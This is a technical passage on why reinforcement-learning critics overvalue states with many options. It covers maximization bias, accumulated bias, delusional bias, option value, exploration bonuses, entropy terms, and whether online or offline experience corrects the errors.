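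The agent chose at random 10% of the time, so it had to go left in at least 5% of episodes. Q-learning at first overestimated the value of going left, and after 500 episodes the agent still went left almost twice as often as it should have.

Taking the maximum is enough to produce this overestimate. If the agent estimated each action's value with a plain average and divided its visits evenly among the eight actions, the highest estimate would stay above zero on average until the agent had visited B about 1,620 times. If B offered only one action with the same average reward, the estimate would average −0.1 from the first sample.

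The starting values also contributed, because all the estimates began at zero, above the true value of −0.1. As long as any action in B is untried, the highest estimate there cannot be below zero, so going left cannot look worse than going right. The example therefore exaggerates the effect of taking the maximum.

Going left in an extra 5% of episodes loses only 0.005 per episode. Such a small loss is typical when the options are nearly equal in value and the noise is large compared with the differences between them. A large loss requires either very noisy estimates or many small errors that add up.

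The example also doesn't show whether the agent was attracted to options or averse to ending the episode, since its other choice was to stop at once. *ADDQ* includes a grid world in which ending is not the only alternative. The grid has sixteen squares, with a goal, a false goal and a region where rewards are low and very random. Q-learning strongly overestimated the value of moves into and within this region, so the agent spent much of its exploration there. This supports the part of premise 2 about noisy estimates, but it is little evidence about the number of options, because the squares in the region do not offer more actions than the others.

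### From twenty to eighty arms

The best measurement of how the number of options affects the error comes from *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, which used a single state with 20 to 80 actions, or arms. Every arm gives a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, then returns the agent to the same state, so the state's true value is 0. The table gives Q-learning's highest estimate after 10,000 updates with a discount factor of 0.95, averaged over 1,000 runs.

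| Arms | Highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 24.64 |
| 40 | 32.84 |
| 60 | 36.72 |
| 80 | 39.60 |

The paper also varied the noise while keeping 40 arms. Standard deviations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave highest estimates of 16.30, 32.84, 48.81 and 65.30, almost exactly in proportion. Spreading out the starting values had little effect. Both results agree with the theory, in which the bias is σ times a factor that depends on the number of options and the amount of data.

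Going from 20 to 80 arms multiplied the overestimate by 1.6. A single maximum would have grown by a factor of 1.3 if each arm had received a fixed number of samples, and by a factor of 2.6 if the 10,000 updates had been divided evenly among the arms. The measured growth lies between these because the agent did not divide its choices evenly. It chose at random with a probability that shrank over time, about 200 times in the whole run, and otherwise took the arm with the highest estimate.

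This is good evidence that more near-equal options mean more overestimation when the total amount of experience is fixed. It is weaker evidence that an agent would prefer states with more options, because each run had only one state, so the agent never chose between a room with 20 arms and one with 80.

The remark in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* about states with unequal action sets concerns that choice. The paper's theorems don't establish the attraction described in the remark, because they assume a fixed exploration rule that does not depend on the estimates. The attraction would also weaken itself to some extent, since every extra visit to the state with many actions provides more data about those actions.

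### Longer futures

A bias that is small at each step can become large if many steps follow. Suppose the maximum adds b to the target at every update. A state that is one choice away from the end of the episode then has a bias of b. A state before it has its own b plus the discounted bias of the next state, which makes b + γb. With n choices ahead the bias is

b + γb + γ²b + … + γⁿ⁻¹b = b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

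If each update adds a bias of b and the episode never ends, the accumulated bias grows to b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1.0, a hundred times the bias of a single update.

| Choices remaining | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| No end | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

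Bias also accumulates this way in the arms experiment, because each arm leads back to the same state. If the estimates had settled after 10,000 updates, a highest estimate of 24.64 with γ = 0.95 would mean a bias of only 1.2 per step, about an eighth of the standard deviation of one reward. With 80 arms, the bias would be 2.0 per step.

Terminal states have none of this bias, as in the corridor. Suppose an agent can end an episode now for a reward of x, or continue with a lower true value, y. It wrongly continues if the accumulated bias is larger than x − y. With a bias of 1.0, it would turn down a reward of 0.9 even if the true value of continuing were 0.

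The accumulated bias does not always lead to a wrong choice. If all episodes last the same number of steps, every action leads to a state with the same time remaining, so biases that depend only on the time remaining cancel. If ending is a failure, such as a robot falling over, the agent should continue anyway, so the bias doesn't change its choice. A long stretch with only one possible action at each step adds nothing to b. The bias leads to a wrong choice when ending is the better option, its advantage is small compared with the accumulated bias, and the alternative is a long series of choices among near-equal actions. Underestimates accumulate in the same way and make ending look better than it is.

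Accumulation can also magnify the difference in bias between two states when neither ends the episode. If an agent passes through one option-rich state and then returns to ordinary ones, the relative bias is only the extra overestimation at that state. If it enters a region where every state is option-rich and stays there, the extra overestimation builds up at each step. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.01 per step becomes a relative bias of 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100. This buildup would apply more to resources that last than to a single moment with many choices.

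There is little direct evidence on how the error depends on the length of the future. Van Hasselt's roulette player could walk away at any time, and Sutton and Barto's agent could delay the end of the episode by one step. Neither experiment varied the length of the future while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show how much of the error came from length.

### Thrun and Schwartz's failure theorems

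Thrun and Schwartz worked out when the accumulated error should prevent Q-learning from finding the best policy. They considered tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal and every action has a predictable result. The agent can follow the best route to the goal only if the estimated values rise with every step.

Their first theorem assumes that every update along the route has the largest expected overestimate. By their lemma, this is c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) before discounting, for n actions with errors of at most ε. Starting from the correct value of 1 for the last move, each earlier value is

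qᵢ = γ(qᵢ₊₁ + c)

The values rise toward the goal only if γ + γc ≤ 1, so they expect Q-learning to fail if

γ > 1/(1 + c)

This is the same condition as in the comparison between continuing and ending. Each update adds b = γc to the target, so the inequality becomes b/(1 − γ) > 1. Learning fails when the bias from continuing forever is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. In the earlier example with five actions and ε = 0.3, c is 0.2, so learning fails when γ is above 0.83.

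The second case gives stricter limits, although it looks easier for the learner, and these limits tighten as the route gets longer. Q-learning has already learned the correct value of every state on the route except the first, which is L steps from the last, so no overestimate at the second state offsets the one at the first. The correct difference between the first two values is γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ. If the expected overestimate γc is larger than this difference, the first state looks better than the second and the agent has no reason to move on.

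A high discount factor γ gives neighbouring states almost the same value. A low γ also leaves little difference between them near the start, because the value of a distant goal has shrunk to almost nothing there. The best compromise is γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1), and if the errors are too large even for this value, no discount factor will work. For L = 60 and five actions, ε has to be below 0.00943, so the function approximator must be accurate to within 1% of the reward for reaching the goal.

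The number of actions has a limited effect on this result. As n grows, (n − 1)/(n + 1) rises from 0.67 for five actions toward 1, so going beyond five actions can increase the overestimate by at most half. The effect is limited because Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors with a fixed maximum size. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, and the highest error keeps rising slowly, on average, as actions are added.

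Thrun and Schwartz varied the discount factor γ from 0.1 to 0.98 in experiments with the simulated robot. In results averaged over eight runs with their best function approximator, learning failed completely at 0.98. This agrees with the theorems, but overestimation may not have been the only cause, because a discount factor close to 1 also makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart and slows the spread of information from the goal.

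The theorems apply even when all the states along the route have the same number of actions and the same errors. The estimates still go wrong because states at different distances from the goal have accumulated different amounts of bias. The predicted result is that the agent fails to reach its goal, which is a weaker conclusion than that it seeks out flexibility.

### Options that no single policy can use

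A critic can overvalue a state with many options even when its data contain no noise. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier described this error in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value-iteration* (2018) and called it delusional bias. It arises because a function approximator can represent only some policies, while Q-learning picks the best action in each state separately. The resulting value may depend on a combination of actions that no policy the approximator can represent would take.

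A robot comes to two doors in turn. It earns 1 if it turns left at the first and right at the second, and 0 otherwise. Because of how its critic represents the doors, the turn with the higher estimate at one door also has the higher estimate at the other. Working backward without discounting, Q-learning gives the second door a value of 1, because turning right there earns 1. It then gives turning left at the first door a value of 1 too. But a robot that follows the critic's highest estimates can only turn left twice or right twice, so it earns nothing. If a guaranteed reward of 0.5 was available elsewhere, the robot has given it up for a combination of turns it cannot make.

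In practice the approximator would also fit these targets imperfectly, so its final estimate could be higher or lower than 1. Lu and colleagues found that such conflicts can cause underestimates as well as overestimates, and can keep the estimates from converging.

Delusional bias differs from maximization bias in what makes it worse. More data does not reduce it, because every target in the example is correct for its own door. It also does not depend on near-equal options, since one turn at each door is plainly better than the other. It requires a limited approximator and later choices that conflict. A table with a separate entry for every state and action has no such conflicts.

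States with many options might be more prone to this error, because their values depend on more later choices that could turn out to be incompatible. This plausibly extends premise 2, but the error can go in either direction, so it can't simply be added to the bias from taking the maximum. Lu and colleagues addressed the error by storing with each value a record of the policies that could produce it, and combining values only when at least one policy is consistent with all the choices behind them.

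## Genuine option value, exploration bonuses and entropy terms

A critic can correctly assign a high value to an option-rich state. Keeping options open often has real value, developers sometimes add a bonus for untried actions, and some popular training methods reward a system for spreading its choices over many actions. A preference for open options is weak evidence of maximization bias until we rule out these other causes.

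### Two projects

An agent has to carry out one of two projects. Each independently gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the agent has to choose blindly, it gets 0 on average. If it learns both outcomes before choosing, it gets +1 unless both rewards are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so it gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. An agent with only one project would get 0 on average even if it knew the outcome in advance, so having the second project adds 0.5. This is genuine option value, the gain from keeping choices open when better information will arrive before the agent chooses.

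Now suppose both projects always give a reward of 0, but errors make the critic's estimate of each one +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate again averages 0.5, but the agent gets 0 whichever project it picks.

Genuine option value and maximization bias both arise because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. For genuine option value, the average is over outcomes that the agent will see before it acts, while for maximization bias it is over errors that training happened to leave in the critic, which the agent cannot see. The values given by a critic with no errors already include genuine option value. For example, if the next state shows whether each project will pay, the maximum is +1 in three of the four possible next states and −1 in the fourth, so the average is 0.5.

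Real estimates often mix information with error. Suppose the projects pay +1 or −1 as before, and the agent's forecast for each is right 75% of the time. A project with a forecast of +1 then pays only 0.5 on average. The table shows what happens if the critic treats each forecast as the actual payoff.

| Accuracy of forecasts | Critic's value | Average payoff | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
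| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the forecasts are 75% accurate, half of the critic's estimated value is real. A critic that shrank each forecast to +0.5 or −0.5 would estimate the value correctly, at 0.25, and would still assign a higher value to having two projects than to having one.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists worked out genuine option value in the 1970s, when they studied whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in the same year, argued that preserving the land has an extra value, now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

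Suppose a government can develop a valley this year or next, and can't undo the development. Developing it now brings a benefit of 0.2 this year. After that, a developed valley will be worth either 1 more or 1 less than a wild one, with equal probability, and the government will find out which before next year's decision. Developing now is worth 0.2 on average, because the later gain and loss cancel out. Waiting is worth 0.5 on average, because the government will then develop only if a developed valley is worth more. A government that ignored what it would learn would value waiting at 0 and would develop now.

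The gain from waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. If the government knew that a developed valley would be worth exactly as much as a wild one, or if the news never came, waiting would be worth 0. If the government could restore the valley for free, developing now would be worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the government would have no reason to wait.

Economists use "option value" for more than one quantity. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on preserving the land, which is 0.5 here. The option value in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment is the net value of preserving, which is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In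 the valley, that value of information is 0.3, because the news raises the best achievable result from 0.2 to 0.5.

The government has only one goal and is unsure how to achieve it, whereas POWER concerns usefulness for many different goals. A system with a perfect critic would therefore keep its options open in situations like this one, even if it had a single fixed task.

### Simulated prices of American options

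When analysts price financial options by simulation, their estimates contain both genuine option value and overestimation. An American call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price on any date up to its expiry. At each date, the option is worth the larger of the payoff from buying now and the expected value of waiting. For options on several assets, exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so analysts simulate future prices to estimate the value of waiting.

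*Pricing American-style securities using simulation* (Broadie and Glasserman, 1997) proposes a method that gives two estimates of a security's price, one biased high and one biased low. *Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices* (Broadie, Glasserman and Jain, 1997) works through a small example. The holder can buy a share for $100 today, in six months or in a year. In one simulation, the share is at $105.67 after six months, so buying then would pay $5.67. Three simulated continuations from that point pay $12.66, $0 and $8.41 at the end of the year, which average $6.85 after discounting. The high estimate of the option's value at that point is the larger of $5.67 and $6.85, so it is $6.85.

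This estimate uses the same three payoffs both to decide whether to wait and to value waiting, which biases it upward in the same way that the maximum biases Q-learning's value estimates.

The low estimate uses two of the payoffs to make the decision and reserves the third to value it. If the discounted average of the two is above $5.67, the holder waits and receives the reserved payoff. Otherwise, the holder buys at once. Reserving each payoff in turn gives $5.67, $0 and $8.20, for an average of $4.62. This one simulation gave a high estimate of $4.16 and a low estimate of $3.43 for the option as a whole.

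The exact value of waiting at the six-month point is $7.20, so even the high estimate was too low in this simulation, although it is too high on average. The exact value includes $1.53 of genuine option value, which is how much more waiting to see the final price is worth than buying at once.

Broadie and Glasserman (1997), in *A Stochastic Mesh Method for Pricing High-Dimensional American Options*, proved the upward bias for a different simulation method. They then applied the simulation's rule for buying or waiting to newly simulated prices. This second estimate is biased downward, because no rule can have a higher average payoff than the best one, which gives the option's true value. Both biases vanish as the simulation grows. Some bias is hard to avoid in a limited simulation, and Broadie and colleagues cite a proof that no unbiased estimate exists under reasonable restrictions.

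Comparing a critic's estimates with the returns from new episodes is the same kind of test. If the critic is meant to estimate the value of the best policy, the gap between the estimates and the returns includes both the critic's overestimate and the return the agent loses by choosing imperfectly. A gap therefore shows that something is wrong, but it can be larger than the overestimate.

### Optimism toward untried actions

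An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never discover that a neglected action is better. Many exploration methods therefore add a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried, a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. A typical bonus is c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and c is a constant the developer chooses.

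Such a bonus stands in for a real benefit. Suppose an untried action pays either +1 every time or −1 every time, with equal probability, and the familiar alternative pays 0. If the agent has only one choice left, trying the new action is worth 0 on average. If it has ten choices left, trying it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, because the agent can repeat a success and abandon a failure after one attempt. This is genuine option value, and the agent gets the information by acting.

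Maximization bias also makes an agent optimistic, but van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing this with the optimism that exploration bonuses create. Overestimates from maximization bias arise only after the critic has updated its values, and they describe the result as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

For example, suppose two actions are both truly worth 0. The agent has tried action a 16 times, with an average result of 0.3, and action b once, with a result of 0. If the agent goes by the estimates alone, it takes a, whose estimate is too high because of luck. The critic stores that estimate like any other value, without recording how uncertain it is. With a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried, a scores 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and b scores 0 + 1 = 1. The agent then tries b, because the bonus is larger for the action it knows less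 about.

Van Hasselt and colleagues warn that uneven overestimates could do harm if they are not concentrated at states the system needs to learn more about. If premise 2 is right and the largest overestimates are at poorly sampled states, they will act partly as an unplanned exploration bonus, leading the system to visit those states and get feedback that corrects its estimates. The concentration of errors that makes the argument interesting therefore also makes them easier to correct, at least for a system that can gather new experience.

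A bonus added to the reward enters the critic's targets, and bootstrapping spreads it to earlier states. The critic's values will then exceed the task's returns even if the critic has no estimation error. A bonus used only to choose actions does not change the critic's values.

Some methods apply optimism only for part of training. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Early in training, it inflates the value estimates that guide the actor, which encourages the actor to visit uncertain states. An agent drawn to unfamiliar states by inflated values during that period is therefore behaving as its developers intended.

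### A reward for randomness

Maximum-entropy methods such as SAC reward a policy for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. The entropy of a policy π in a given state is

−Σ π(a) ln π(a)

This is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, and ln M if it chooses among M actions with equal probability. At each step the system earns the task reward plus α times the entropy. The constant α is the temperature, which has nothing to do with the learning rate despite the shared symbol. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, give the value of a state under the best policy for this combined reward, known as its soft value:

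V = α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α)

To see why, define a policy π∗(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α). Its probabilities add up to 1 because of how V is defined, and rearranging gives Q(a) = V + α ln π∗(a). Any policy π then earns

Σ π(a)[Q(a) − α ln π(a)] = V − α Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π∗(a))

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. It is never negative and is zero only if π equals π∗, so no policy can achieve more than V.

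If all M actions have the same value Q, the formula reduces to

V = Q + α ln M

With α = 0.2, this adds nothing for a single action, 0.14 for two equally good actions and 0.42 for eight. As with maximization bias, extra actions add much only if they are nearly as good as the best one. A second action that is worse by 0.2 adds only 0.06, and one that is worse by 1 adds about 0.001.

The increments also build up over time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always has eight equally good actions collects a total entropy reward of about 42, while one that always has two collects about 14. Unless the task rewards are large by comparison, the agent will go where it has more near-equal actions. Developers mostly add an entropy term to encourage exploration and stabilize learning, but it also makes a preference for options part of the objective.

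This preference can lead the agent to the wrong choice even when its value estimates are exact. If one state offers a single action worth 0.3 and another offers eight actions worth 0 each, their soft values at α = 0.2 are 0.30 and 0.42, so the agent prefers the worse state. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows this in a small problem with continuous actions. Only one range of actions leads to a state from which the agent can reach a positive reward, and it must then act correctly to get it. After training converged, SAC's policy centred on actions outside that range, while PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, learned the right range.

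Two checks rule out estimation error as the main explanation. The paper analytically calculated the soft values and the best policy for the combined reward. It also trained separate networks to estimate values without the entropy term, and these ranked the two branches correctly. This is convincing evidence that an entropy term can reverse the ranking of states, although the problem was designed to produce this result.

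*Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy instead of rewarding its entropy, which can remove the reward for having more actions. If the reference policy picks every action with equal probability, a state with M actions that each have value Q has a soft value of Q. The two versions differ by α ln M at each step, which is a harmless constant if every state has the same number of actions. If the number varies, they can rank states differently. With the penalty, however, a state with one good action and seven very bad ones is worth 0.42 less than the good action when α = 0.2.

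### Errors with the same formula

Random errors can produce exactly the same increment as the entropy term. Suppose M actions are all worth Q, and the critic's errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. With location m and scale α, the probability that an error is below x is

exp(−exp(−(x − m)/α))

The mean of this distribution is m + 0.577α, so the errors average zero if m = −0.577α. The highest of the M estimates is below x only if all of them are, so we multiply M such probabilities together:

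exp(−M exp(−(x − Q − m)/α)) = exp(−exp(−(x − Q − m − α ln M)/α))

The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution with the same scale, shifted up by α ln M, so the highest estimate averages Q + α ln M. With α = 0.2, the overestimate is 0.14 for two actions and 0.42 for eight, the same as the entropy term.

The match also holds when actions differ in value. The highest estimate then averages α ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α), the full soft value. If we trained the critic many times, each action would have the highest estimate in a fraction of runs equal to its probability under the maximum-entropy policy. We couldn't tell from the average values, or from how often each action ranked highest, whether the developer had added an entropy term or the critic had made errors.

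The match is exact only for independent Gumbel errors, but it is close for other errors. A Gumbel error with a scale of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.26. Normal errors with the same standard deviation inflate the maximum by 0.14 for two actions and by 0.37 for eight.

Garg and colleagues give a reason to expect roughly Gumbel errors in practice. The maximum of many independent errors tends toward a Gumbel distribution if their tails are thin enough, and taking further maxima preserves that shape. On a simulated running task, they found that a Gumbel distribution fitted the differences between SAC's estimates and its training targets better than a normal distribution did. This evidence is indirect because the training targets are not the true values. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in a network are correlated across states and actions, which weakens the tendency toward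 a Gumbel distribution.

The same formula can also describe genuine option value. In the economists McFadden and Rust's model, a person sees features of each option that an outside observer does not, and these features change the real payoffs by independent Gumbel amounts. For example, a commuter with eight routes that are equally good on average might check the traffic each morning before choosing. If traffic changes each route's value by an independent, zero-mean Gumbel amount with a scale of 0.2, having eight routes is worth 0.42 more than having one. An increment of α ln M can therefore come from a designed reward, an error or a real gain.

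### Telling the four apart

Suppose a state has eight actions that are each worth 0 on average, and the critic values the state at 0.42. The 0.42 could come from genuine option value, as in the commuter's case, from Gumbel errors with a scale of 0.2, from an exploration bonus of 0.42 on each action, or from an entropy term with α = 0.2. The table compares these four causes, assuming that the errors and the bonus both shrink with the square root of the number of visits. The last column is for a state with one action, also worth 0 on average, that the agent has tried as often as each of the eight.

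| Cause | Critic's value | Average return | Value with 100 times the data | Value with one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine option value | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Maximization bias | 0.42 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.42 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Entropy term | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

Comparing the critic's prediction with the return from the task's reward alone identifies genuine option value, because only the commuter receives what the critic predicted. Of the other three, only the entropy term persists with more data, since the system keeps earning the entropy reward however well it knows the actions. Maximization bias and the exploration bonus shrink at the same rate, but the bonus also applies in states that offer no choice of action.

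Three of the four causes make the critic's value exceed the task's return, so a larger gap at option-rich states is not enough to establish maximization bias. Comparing SAC's soft values with task returns would show such a gap even if the critic were perfect. Researchers can count the same rewards on both sides by adding the entropy reward and any bonus to the measured return, or by training a separate critic on the task reward alone.

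Duplicating an action also helps to distinguish the effect of estimation error from that of an entropy term. In the earlier example of forty buttons that open the same door, an entropy term with α = 0.2 adds 0.74 to the value of standing in front of them. Maximization bias adds little, because the forty estimates share their errors. Genuine option value adds nothing, because the agent can do no more with forty buttons than with one.

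These comparisons need many runs, because a single run could easily show a gap at option-rich states by chance. Cetin and Celiktutan compared estimated with actual returns for two extensions of SAC, with ten runs of each, and found that the bias varied between tasks, methods and stages of training, and even between runs that differed only in their random seed.

With a constant learning rate, extra data eventually stops reducing maximization bias, so the bias can look as permanent as an entropy term. Lowering the learning rate would reduce the bias but leave the entropy term's contribution unchanged.

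## Whether experience corrects the error

Overestimation can distort a policy only while it lasts. An agent that overvalues a state tends to go there, which produces the data that correct the estimate. This counts against premise 3, that experience does not remove the overestimation in time.

### The correcting loop

Suppose a critic estimates a state's value at 1.0 when its true value is 0.4, and the only alternative is correctly valued at 0.6. The agent goes to the overvalued state and receives 0.4. The temporal-difference error is negative, so the estimate falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls by 0.06 on the first visit and drops below 0.6 after 11 visits, when the agent switches to the alternative.

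The correction stops there, with the estimate at 0.59. The agent now chooses correctly, but the critic still overestimates the state by 0.19 and will continue to while the agent stays away. Feedback corrects the agent's choices before it fully corrects the critic's estimates, so finding overestimates in a trained critic does not show that they affect the agent's behaviour.

### Eight noisy actions behind one choice

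*Maxmin Q-learning* tests the loop in a version of Sutton and Barto's problem, where the agent goes right for a reward of 0 or left to state B, which has eight noisy actions. In this version, the rewards in B are uniformly distributed within 1 of a common mean, and the learning rate is 0.01. The paper measures the gap between how often the agent goes left and how often the best policy would, averaged over 5,000 runs.

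When the average reward in B was +0.1, moving left was the best choice, and Q-learning learned this fastest because overestimation led the agent to visit B and find that it was worth visiting. Double Q-learning underestimated B and settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1, overestimation only slowed Q-learning down, and every method still reached the best policy.

These averages come from the paper's figure, while its text gives +1 and −1. The smaller values are more plausible because, with an average of +1, no reward in B could be negative, so it would be hard for any method to learn to avoid B.

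The experiment is evidence against premise 3, but its conditions made the error easier to correct. The agent gathered its own data, received rewards within two moves and stored its values in a table, and its random moves kept taking it to both sides.

### Disappointing options that the agent stops trying

An agent that follows its estimates corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If an option disappoints at first through bad luck, the agent stops choosing it and never learns that it is better than it seemed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the effect remains even if the agent keeps trying a disappointing option, but less often.

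*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives exact formulas for a case with two arms, a and b, which each give a reward of 1 or 0. The agent tries each arm once, then makes a third draw from the arm with the higher result, or from a if they tie. The table shows the calculation for arms that each give 1 half the time, averaged over the two possible results of the third draw.

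| First results of a and b | Third draw | Estimate of a | Estimate of b | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | a | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | a | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 | b | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 0 | a | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Both arms are worth 0.5. After three draws, each arm's estimate is on average too low by 0.0625, but the higher of the two is too high by 0.1875. That excess was 0.25 after the first two draws, so taking the third draw from the arm with the higher estimate cut it by a quarter. Drawing from a random arm instead would not have reduced it on average, so following the highest estimate speeds up the correction.

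Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain how both biases can be present at once. For an arm named in advance, the bias of its average equals

−Cov(average, number of draws) / E[number of draws]

An arm's average is biased downward if the agent draws more often from an arm that has done well. The bias is minus the covariance between the average and the number of draws, divided by the expected number of draws. Here the covariance for arm a is 0.109 and the expected number of draws is 1.75, so the bias is about −0.0625. Picking an arm because its average is highest adds an upward bias, and the total can have either sign. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate, so both biases affect it.

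The upward bias dominates early, when every option has only a few samples, and it lasts longer if the agent spreads its choices evenly. The downward bias dominates later if the agent stops exploring. Suppose option a pays 1 in 60% of draws and option b in 50%, and both otherwise pay 0. In a fifth of runs, a first pays 0 and b first pays 1. The estimate of a is then 0 and the estimate of b always stays above 0, so a greedy agent chooses b forever, and the estimated value of the state settles at 0.5 instead of 0.6. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with three arms, the downward bias for the best arm levelled off under greedy choice, but it soon approached zero under a method that favours options with few samples.

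The downward bias also affects the choice between states with many options and states with few. Suppose an agent can always take a safe reward of 0 or go to a state whose actions all have the same average reward, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The agent tries every action once and then always chooses the option with the highest observed average. Random walk theory gives the chance that it eventually leaves the state for good.

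| Average reward | One action | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | leaves in 87% of runs | leaves in 32% of runs |
| −0.1 | leaves in every run, after 7.5 tries on average | leaves in every run, after 60 tries on average |

If the state is worth avoiding, extra options attract the agent only temporarily. It stops choosing the eight losing actions after 60 tries, but if it divided its tries evenly, the highest estimate would stay above zero on average for about 1,620 tries.

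If the state is worth visiting, the agent's preference for it is permanent unless exploration continues. The agent abandons the state only after poor results from all eight actions, so it keeps the option-rich state far more often than an equally good state with one action. In the long run, no estimate is too high. The preference lasts because the agent underestimates good states that offer few options.

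### How the learning rate affects the speed of correction

Bootstrapping can make correction very slow. If a state leads back to itself, like the roulette table, and its value is too high, the target contains the same error multiplied by γ. An update with learning rate α therefore removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error. With γ = 0.95 and a fixed learning rate of 0.05, the error halves after 277 updates. With a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates so far, the error shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.05, so n must grow about a millionfold to halve it.

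Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, compared shrinking and fixed learning rates on a grid of nine squares with very noisy rewards. The starting square's true value was about 0.36. Q-learning overestimated it by 14.43 with a shrinking rate and by 0.095 with a rate fixed at 0.05. The fixed rate also earned more reward. A fixed rate never averages out all the noise, but it lets the large errors from early training fade.

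### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a system only on recorded experience, so the system cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. Suppose the records for the three-square corridor contain only walks straight down. The critic has no data on going up from s2 and estimates its value at 1.0 instead of 0.73. Its other starting estimates are correct. Going down from s2 is worth 0.90, so the policy goes up from s2 and back down from s1 forever, never reaching the reward. Bootstrapping also raises the estimated value of going down from s1, which should be 0.81, to 0.90. A walker that could try the upward move would soon correct the critic's estimate, as in the earlier corridor example.

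The wrong guess is an extrapolation error, an error in the value of an action that the data do not cover. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the maximum in the target can select such an action and pass its error back to states that the data do cover. A low training error does not rule this out, because a network can fit an incomplete dataset almost perfectly while its values elsewhere are arbitrarily wrong (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

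Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured how much fresh experience helps. They used DreamerV3, a method that trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, on 31 robot and game tasks. One agent gathered its own data, and others learned only from that agent's records. In a simple maze, only the agent that gathered its own data reached the goal. Two offline agents wandered into places the data hardly covered. The squares along their final paths had medians of 54.5 and 37 visits in the records, compared with 650 for the successful agent. Offline agents also did worse in many of the other tasks. An agent that could add to its dataset regained the lost performance with new experience equal to 6% of the dataset. These agents also had errors in their learned models, so the experiment does not isolate errors in the critic.

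*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) provides the clearest evidence about the critic. The study trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. Both agents learned from the same data in the same order, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. In about 12 games it strongly overestimated the values of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the performance gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

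Ostrovski and colleagues also showed that overestimation was not the main cause of the failure. When they gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that the network generalized wrongly to actions rare in the data, and that bootstrapping made those errors larger.

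Offline learning could strengthen premise 2, because every untried action in a state is another chance for a wrong guess to be the highest estimate. Pong, which has only three actions, was one of the games where the passive agent did well. But Ostrovski and colleagues point out that mistakes in Pong often have no lasting consequences, and we can't tell from one game whether that or the small number of actions explains the result.

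Extrapolation error may also favour extreme movements rather than flexibility. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined robot datasets in which the average size of the recorded actions was 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum. The actions that the critic rated highest were almost always at the edge of the allowed range, because the critic had extended a rising trend beyond its data.

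### Heavy reuse of old experience

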